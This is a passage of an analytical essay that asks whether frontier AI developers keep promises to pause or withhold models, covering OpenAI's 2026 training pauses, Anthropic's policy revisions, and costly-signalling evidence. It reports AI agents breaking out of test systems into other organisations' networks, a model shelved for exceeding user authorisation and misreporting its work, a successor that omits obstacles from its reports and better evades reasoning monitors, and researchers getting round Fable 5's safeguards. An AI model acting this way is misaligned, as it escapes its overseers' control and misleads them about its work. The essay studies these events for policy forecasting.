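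OpenAI says it met both of its conditions before it resumed. It also went beyond them by cutting off all internet access for frontier training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not say what improvements would justify restoring access.

It is debatable whether the trigger required this pause. OpenAI said it paused because its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, and the leak in the containment cast doubt on whether they did. If the framework did require the pause, September is a better example than August of a developer honouring its promise, because OpenAI stopped nearly everything and did not resume until it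 had met a condition it had published in advance.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For those 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched that month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model fell short particularly in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done.

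OpenAI never released that version and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. This was a case of withholding, and it left OpenAI without an updated flagship for nearly two months, although GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. OpenAI now cites it as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

It is unclear what standard OpenAI applied. The company did not say that GPT-6.1 had reached a new capability level, so it seems to have based its decision on a general view of the model's behaviour. It is also unclear whether the replacement had overcome both faults. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews in detail, found the model more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back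 GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been better than GPT-6.1 here, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough to meet it or OpenAI lowered it.

OpenAI rated the new model Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High in AI self-improvement. Thezvi gave the company credit for admitting this, but did not expect its extra safeguards to be enough in the cases that mattered most.

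### Short pauses and long ones

All these stops were short. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and the September pause no more than eleven days. OpenAI gave no starting date for the hold on its largest run, but even if it began on 20 July, when the company traced the break-in to its own agents, it would have lasted only 39 days.

OpenAI also decided when each stop began, what it covered and when it ended. A pause on those terms is much easier to begin than one that somebody else has to agree to end. Most of the stops also came with a repair that engineers could finish in weeks. Even a company that didn't intend to keep its promises would probably have made many of the same repairs, because the agents were breaking out of their test systems and into other people's. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according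 to The Straits Times.

OpenAI reported that the stops caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify the delays. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is a small sum for a company of this size.

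The episodes are fair evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of a few weeks when something is plainly broken and it knows how to fix it. Its decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 and to give up training a model in September are somewhat better evidence of willingness, since it abandoned work it had already paid for. A forecaster should not count the episodes as four or five separate successes, because they involved one company over a few months and most of them followed from the same weakness in its research systems.

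None of these cases tested what OpenAI would do if it did not know how to make a model safe. It could face that situation fairly soon. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If a later model could evade them reliably, OpenAI could not fix the problem by patching a server. It would have to wait for a research result that might take years, while its competitors carried on.

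On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Two days later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cited an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced that it would do either.

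## How often do developers rewrite a trigger before it binds?

OpenAI's 2025 framework was still in force when Astra reached the Critical threshold, so the company had to act under the rules it had published. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its general promise to stop in February 2026, before any of its models had, in its own judgement, reached the levels at which that promise would have been hardest to keep. A promised pause can also fail to happen because the developer amends the promise, and a forecaster who asks only whether a developer obeys its current rules will miss this.

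### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself. Each level required its own protections, and Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could not meet them. Scaling meant making its models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

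Anthropic wrote that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

Anthropic did say that it would update the policy periodically and might correct the existing levels. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how one exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would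 also have to press the US government to act. From then on, every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle, although many readers did not understand it that way.

### What version 3.0 removed, and what replaced it

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop but kept the protections it already had in place. It turned some of its promises about future models into recommendations for the whole industry. One was to have security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Another was to make a case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy removes that threshold and recommends a "strong argument" for safety only at a much higher level of capability.

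Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also reversed its starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, but the new one begins with weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. This matters because Anthropic expects that it will often not know which situation it is in. If it could not tell what its rivals were doing, the old duty to stop would still have applied, but the new duties to delay would not.

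Anthropic added three measures to make its decisions more visible. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic says it had met two of the goals by 2 April, having launched research projects on unusually strong security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

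Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and Anthropic must explain in them why the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, must approve the report. The third measure is outside review of these reports. Version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, though Anthropic said it was already running trials of such reviews.

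None of these measures obliges Anthropic to stop. It could acknowledge in a published report that the risk was high, obtain the approvals and continue. Outsiders would at least learn of the decision, which they might not have if the company had quietly interpreted the old rule so that it didn't apply.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next 134 days. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the rate of overall AI progress, not doubling the productivity of researchers. It also stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The statement corrects the reading that the new policy was a decision never to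 pause, but it is of little use for forecasting, because every company is free to stop its own work. Anthropic used this freedom when it delayed training for six weeks in November.

In version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, on 26 May, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Crossing that threshold does not trigger either of Anthropic's promises to delay. In version 3.4, on 8 July, it narrowed the research threshold again and reduced the number of employees who must receive the full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. It said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

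Outsiders may get no warning of Anthropic's next revision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the differences, but it may do so on the day the revision takes effect.

### Is a promise to stop alone unwise?

Anthropic's case for the February change begins with the claim that the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. This is largely true of misuse, because a criminal who can't get help from one company's model can turn to another's. It is less true of harm a model could do inside its developer's own network, because a company that stops training removes that danger whatever its rivals do. In 2023, Anthropic had warned against relying on comparisons with competitors, writing that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does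 not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic expects that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The claim that a company would lose its lead by pausing is weak for a short pause, because a company six months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be in front. It is convincing for the much longer pause that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had in mind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models reaching the next set of thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing, potentially for years,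 or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic concludes from these two premises that it should not promise to stop regardless of what others do. That is a good reason to make the promise conditional, but the old policy already had a condition. Removing the promise needs a further argument, which Karnofsky bases on his experience inside the company. He counted one ASL-3 goal as a partial success. The goal was to make it hard to trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which was ambitious but turned out to be achievable. The ASL-3 security goal had mixed results, and staff disagreed about what it required. The ASL-4 targets were so distant that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Anthropic considered defining the later levels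 so that it could easily comply with them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

A pause might also alert governments to the danger and persuade them to restrain all developers. Karnofsky doubted that this would work at the point where the old policy would have required a pause. He expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. He thought a company that paused during this period would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

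### Objections to the change

Critics objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. The company's own documents support the objection, since it had told a government that it was acting unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he said he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat every later weakening as dishonourable. This is a reasonable account of how he saw the bargain, but Anthropic received credit for the ambition from people who did not know how much of it might be temporary.

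The timing also drew suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. Karnofsky replied that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, that he did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and that the main purpose was to correct design flaws. The change was therefore probably not a sudden reaction to one model. But the flaw he describes in most detail is that the policy would soon have required a very long pause, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. So by the company's own account, the prospect of a long pause was one reason for the change, which matters to a forecaster whether or not it was a good reason.

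Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a well-known promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they did not expect a worrying Risk Report to do the same. They also feared that other companies would cite the change to excuse weakening their own policies. They were less troubled than some critics, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. If they were right about that, the revision lowered the chance of a pause by less than the change of wording suggests.

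Williams and Freund came to prefer the open revision after comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose the lead. It could also have kept the promise and relied on the exception for careless rivals, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about the constraints than to retain commitments that the company would not follow. An open change also gives governments time to respond, as long as it comes well before the danger.

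### What the other developers changed

OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025. The new version loosened the duty to stop in at least two ways, by dropping persuasion from the risks that could trigger a halt and by adding its competitor clause, which can allow weaker safeguards after a rival's launch. OpenAI's models were then approaching the High level in biology, though none was near Critical. This count excludes the rewrite announced in August 2026 because OpenAI appears not to have published it yet.

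Google DeepMind both tightened and loosened its commitments. In February 2025, it began requiring an approved safety case before the general release of a model at a critical level, but said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it extended the safety review to some large-scale internal use. xAI tightened its rules in August 2025, when it replaced a draft meant for future models with a policy that set a limit for release. Meta published its framework in February 2025 and made no material change to it that year.

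The table uses the earlier test for whether a developer has left its terms intact. An amendment is "looser" if it clearly removes a duty to stop in some case where the old text imposed one, even if it adds duties elsewhere. It is "disputed" if it removes such a duty only on some readings of the old or new text.

| Date | Developer | Main change | Duty to stop | Distance from a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
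| October 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | Signs of self-copying lead to more tests, not automatically to ASL-3; wider exception for careless rivals; new threshold for AI research | Looser | Seven months before it applied ASL-3 protections |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Release needs an approved safety case; adoption may depend on rivals | Disputed | No critical level reported |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, 2.1 | New biological threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Disputed | Two months before ASL-3 |
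| April 2025 | OpenAI, 2 | Persuasion dropped; competitor clause added | Looser | Near High in biology, far from Critical |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | The month it applied ASL-3 |
| August 2025 | xAI | Limit for release replaces a draft | Tighter | Unclear |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Review covers some internal use | Tighter | Early-warning levels reached in some tests |
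| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | General promise to stop removed | Looser | Could barely rule out the next research threshold |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, 3.1 | Research threshold clarified | Disputed | Unclear |
| April and May 2026 | Anthropic, 3.2 and 3.3 | Oversight; biological threshold | Unchanged | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, 3.4 | Research threshold narrowed | Disputed | Unclear |

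In May 2025, Anthropic made a small change to its security standard, to exclude sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it had to meet the standard. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from an employee stealing one, so protection against insiders would add little. That may well be correct. But Karnofsky recalled that some staff had believed the standard did cover sophisticated employees, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. Under that stricter reading, Anthropic might have had to delay its next model, and the change removed that problem.

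### A rough annual rate

Four of these amendments clearly loosened a duty to stop. To get a rate, we divide four by the combined time that each developer had a framework it could have loosened. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that time runs from their first editions in 2023 to the end of November 2026, or about 6.1 years in total. For the other three, we stop counting at the beginning of December 2025, which adds about 3.2 years and leaves out anything they changed in 2026. The rate is 4 ÷ 9.3, or about 0.43 loosenings per developer per year.

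If loosenings came at random at that rate, a developer would have about a 35% chance of making at least one in a given year, and about 58% over two years. The coding matters a great deal, however:

| What counts | Number | Rate per developer-year | Chance of at least one in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a general promise to stop | 1 | 0.11 | 19% |
| Clear loosening | 4 | 0.43 | 58% |
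| Clear or disputed loosening | 8 | 0.86 | 82% |

Even if the coding is right, the middle rate rests on only four events, so its standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.12 to 1.1 a year. That interval also assumes that the events are independent, which successive edits to one company's policy are not. Anthropic made three of the four changes in about 3.2 years. The other developers made one in a combined 6.1 years, a rate of 0.16 a year. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic publishes frequent, small revisions with a list of changes, which makes its loosenings easier to find.

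The middle figure is too high for a forecast about one named trigger, because most loosenings affect only some of the cases in which a developer would have to stop. The change to the insider standard, for example, would not have released Anthropic from a halt over biological misuse. The chance that an amendment removes the particular duty is probably closer to the 19% in the first row, before adjusting for how near the developer is to its threshold.

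That allowance should raise the figure. All four clear loosenings came within months of the developer reaching a relevant threshold, or when it was struggling to rule out having reached the next one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models improved so quickly that these companies were rarely far from some threshold. Engineers also learn what is wrong with a rule when they first try to apply it, so some honest corrections will coincide with self-serving ones. Still, a developer has most to gain from amending a rule just before it would restrict them, and a constant annual rate does not capture this.

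By contrast, OpenAI announced a rewrite in August but released Astra under the old text. It may not have needed to amend anything, because its promise to halt was loose enough for some training to continue. A developer that can interpret its trigger loosely has little reason to change it, so a low rate of amendment is reassuring only when the wording is firm.

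## What do leaders' statements and past costly actions reveal?

Safety frameworks leave developers so much discretion that a forecaster also has to judge the people who will interpret them. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all spoke publicly about slowing down, and some of their companies gave up money or time, citing safety. Much of this is weak evidence, because a company with no intention of stopping could easily have said or done the same.

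### Why a sacrifice is stronger evidence than a statement

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal something that others cannot observe directly, using the example of job applicants. Suppose that some workers produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, and that employers cannot tell them apart. Studying for e years costs the less productive workers e units and the more productive ones, who find it easier, e/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for e years and 1 to everyone else, so studying raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will study only if e is below 1, and the more productive ones only if e is below 2. If employers ask for 1.5 years, only the more productive workers will study, so a degree will identify them even if it taught them nothing.

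The result depends on studying being harder for some workers than for others. If it were equally hard for everyone, either all workers would study or none would, and employers would learn nothing from a degree. Similarly, saying that it takes safety seriously costs a developer almost nothing, whether or not it would pause. Any developer that gives up months of sales loses money, but one that cares little about the danger gets less in return, so it is less likely to give them up.

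Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways state leaders can make a threat believable. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they back down, as when a president makes a threat in public and voters would punish a retreat. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. A developer that publishes a promise to stop ties its hands only to the extent that somebody would punish it for breaking the promise. Anthropic removed its general promise in February 2026 and still had a record-breaking stock market debut in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

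Some actions both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilising its troops whatever happens, but also becomes more likely to win if war comes. In his model, leaders can sometimes bluff, which they cannot do in models where an action only sinks costs or only ties hands. A delay that a developer uses to improve its security is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The developer loses time but ends up with better-protected models, so even one that would ignore its trigger might think the delay worthwhile.

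Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added installment costs, which an actor keeps paying after sending the signal, and reducible costs, which it pays in advance but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when high, but reducible costs could do so even when low. Money spent on the safeguards needed to end a pause is arguably a reducible cost, since a developer that meant to ignore its trigger would get less use from those safeguards.

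### Putting a number on the evidence

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the developer would pause, divided by its probability if the developer would not. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the developers that would pause make a certain statement about safety, and so do 50% of those that would not. The statement's likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2. If 30% of the developers that would pause take some costly action, and only 5% of the others do, the action's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6.

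A forecaster converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. A 20% chance of a pause is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The statement raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. The action raises them to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 60%. If the developer doesn't take the action, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74, and the forecast drops from 20% to about 16%.

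Too few developers have ever faced a trigger for anyone to know the real percentages, so a forecaster has to estimate them, mainly by asking what a developer that was only pretending to be committed would have done.

### What the leaders said in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made the most specific commitments. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a more capable version of the agent swarm that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access to the company, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their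 findings without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

Outsiders can check this promise because evaluators can report what Anthropic let them see. Anthropic has begun to keep it, and METR published findings about the company in November. But thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers were not giving evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, Anthropic has only partly kept a promise that requires it to give up far less than a pause would.

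In November Amodei announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near a precipice. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, which would make a breach hard to detect from outside.

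Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. As thezvi noted, he did not explain how the company would reach that conclusion, so nobody could settle a bet on it. His opposition to a pause is more informative, because a leader who only wanted to seem careful would have kept it to himself. He may have had in mind a pause that China did not join. His words do not rule out a short stop at one company, but they make it less likely that he would order an indefinite one.

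Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators the same kind of access, LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made no new commitment for his company. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, he said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and people still had to work out the details. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

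Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that companies review one another's models, but did not explicitly commit xAI to accepting evaluators. He then said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That remark is more useful to a forecaster than the endorsement because it suggests xAI is more likely to withhold a model than to pause training, which fits a framework that mainly concerns release.

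Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and more than 1,100 other employees of frontier developers. Kaplan had previously defended Anthropic's removal of its promise to stop. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not commit their employers to anything, and they wrote that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

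Commercial motives could explain some of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company benefits from a slowdown that applies to everyone and preserves its lead. It gains much less by slowing alone, so Anthropic's unilateral actions are better evidence of its intentions than its calls for coordination. A likelihood ratio much above 1.2 would be hard to justify for general statements in favour of caution.

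### What the companies gave up

The table lists the main cases other than OpenAI's 2026 pauses. Each ratio is a rough judgement of how much the case should change the odds that the company would honour a trigger even if doing so hurt it considerably. For example, the 2.5 for Mythos Preview assumes that half of the developers that would honour such a trigger would have held the model back as long as its developer did, and that a fifth of the others would have too.

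| Action | Main cost | Voluntary? | Other possible motive | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Nine months' delay in sharing research | Yes | Publicity | 1.1 |
| Anthropic does not release its first Claude model, 2022 | A chance to be first to market | Yes | It had no product ready | 2 |
| Anthropic applies stricter safeguards, May 2025 | Computing power and some blocked legitimate requests | Its own policy required it | Reassuring business customers | 1.5 |
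| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Military business | Yes, under pressure | Reputation with staff and customers | 2 |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | Part of its lead, and sales | Yes | Scarce computing power; publicity | 2.5 |
| Anthropic pauses some training and evaluations, summer 2026 | Several weeks of that work | Yes | Repairs | 1.2 |
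| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Nearly three weeks of sales | No | Government order | 1 |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Unclear | Apparently | The model may not have been ready | 1.1 |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Yes | Security it needed anyway; investors | 1.5 |

A forecaster should not multiply all of Anthropic's ratios together. The same few people made most of these decisions, so each one provides less new evidence once the earlier ones are known.

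Of developers' past costly actions, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview most closely resembles honouring a withholding trigger. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. None of the company's promises to delay covers cyber abilities, so it could have sold the model widely without breaking them. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. A company might restrict a model for other reasons, either because it is short of computing power and prefers a few large customers, or because a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention. But four months is a long time to give up for either reason when rivals are close behind.

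Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and captured much of the market. In hindsight, this was probably the most expensive decision in the table. However, the strength of the signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected at the time, and few people in 2022 foresaw how much a chatbot would earn. Anthropic also had fewer investors and customers to satisfy than it has now.

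Anthropic has acted on a threshold in its own policy only once, when it applied stricter safeguards in May 2025. It did so without waiting for proof of the danger, which is good evidence about the recognition stage. But the safeguards were ready when the model was, so Anthropic didn't have to pause before releasing it.

In February 2026, Anthropic declined to supply the US government with a version of its model that could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept to a published limit while a powerful customer was threatening it. The refusal may also have benefited the company, since Amodei says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. And the refusal concerned how customers use a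 model, so Anthropic could keep training new ones.

The pauses of summer 2026 are weaker evidence. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had recently found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and almost any company would have stopped to fix those tests.

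Anthropic's delay of its next model's training is harder to assess. Tech Trenches complained that no outsider had seen the original start date or would see the real one. But the same post noted that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to protect its models from theft, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, and Anthropic had decided on it before its shares began trading. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, though small-scale research continued.

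Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, but Anthropic still launched two updated models on 9 November. It also used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which a company that would ignore a trigger might also want to do. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original delay, because the company would be giving up time it had not planned to lose.

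Meta's case is hard to weigh. Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but a company can give the same reason when a model is simply unfinished. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model costs it less than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is mainly of historical interest. In February 2019, the company announced this text-writing model but released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI was not yet selling its models, so it lost little by waiting. Several researchers then at the company, including Amodei, later left to found Anthropic, so the decision may reveal as much about them as about today's OpenAI.

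A company's list of its own sacrifices is selective. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) says that Amodei defended Anthropic in October by citing its decision to hold Mythos back for four months and its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi set these examples beside a list from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the removal of the promise to stop. Thezvi accepted that Amodei's examples had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced several of those decisions. Calvin's examples are also costly signals. The computing deals, for instance, make a long pause much more expensive for Anthropic.

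### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it because of US export controls, so this was not a case of a developer voluntarily withdrawing a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government applied the controls on 12 June 2026 to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

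The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Since Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked programmers' harmless requests more often.

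Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious, reporting that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale while fixing the problem if the government had not intervened, so the suspension is no evidence that it would withdraw a model voluntarily.

### Do companies keep cheaper promises?

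In 2023 the White House began collecting eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models, protect them from theft and report what they can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the 16 signatories, which did not include xAI, had kept them. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

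The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The individual results support 17%, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

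A zero may mean only that a company did not publish what it did. The signatories had mostly not promised to do so, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores are equally unreliable. The average for marking AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither got the points automatically.

Companies tended to do well where a promise helped their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Cost does not fully explain the results, though, because companies averaged only 34% on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, which is fairly cheap.

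None of the 30 indicators required a company to stop or delay anything, so a high score is weak evidence that it would pause. Suppose 95% of the developers that would honour a trigger keep a particular promise that is easy to keep, and 90% of those that would not honour one also keep it. Keeping the promise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, which would barely change a forecast. Breaking it has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, which would reduce a 20% chance of a pause to about 11%. A forecaster should give more weight to broken easy promises than to kept ones, provided there is evidence that the company broke the promise and did not merely fail to publish proof of keeping it.

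## How often have scientists and companies in other fields stopped voluntarily?

The 20% chance of a pause that served as a starting point for the likelihood ratios was only an illustration. A real starting estimate has to come largely from outside AI. In each of the ten cases below, five involving scientists and five involving companies, people who could stop an activity received a detailed warning that it might seriously harm others. Most of them were legally free to carry on.

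A case counts here as a stop if the people warned stopped within a year, before a law forced them to, and stayed stopped for as long as they had said they would. The whole field must meet this test in cases involving scientists, but only the firms in question must meet it in cases involving companies.

### When scientists asked one another to stop

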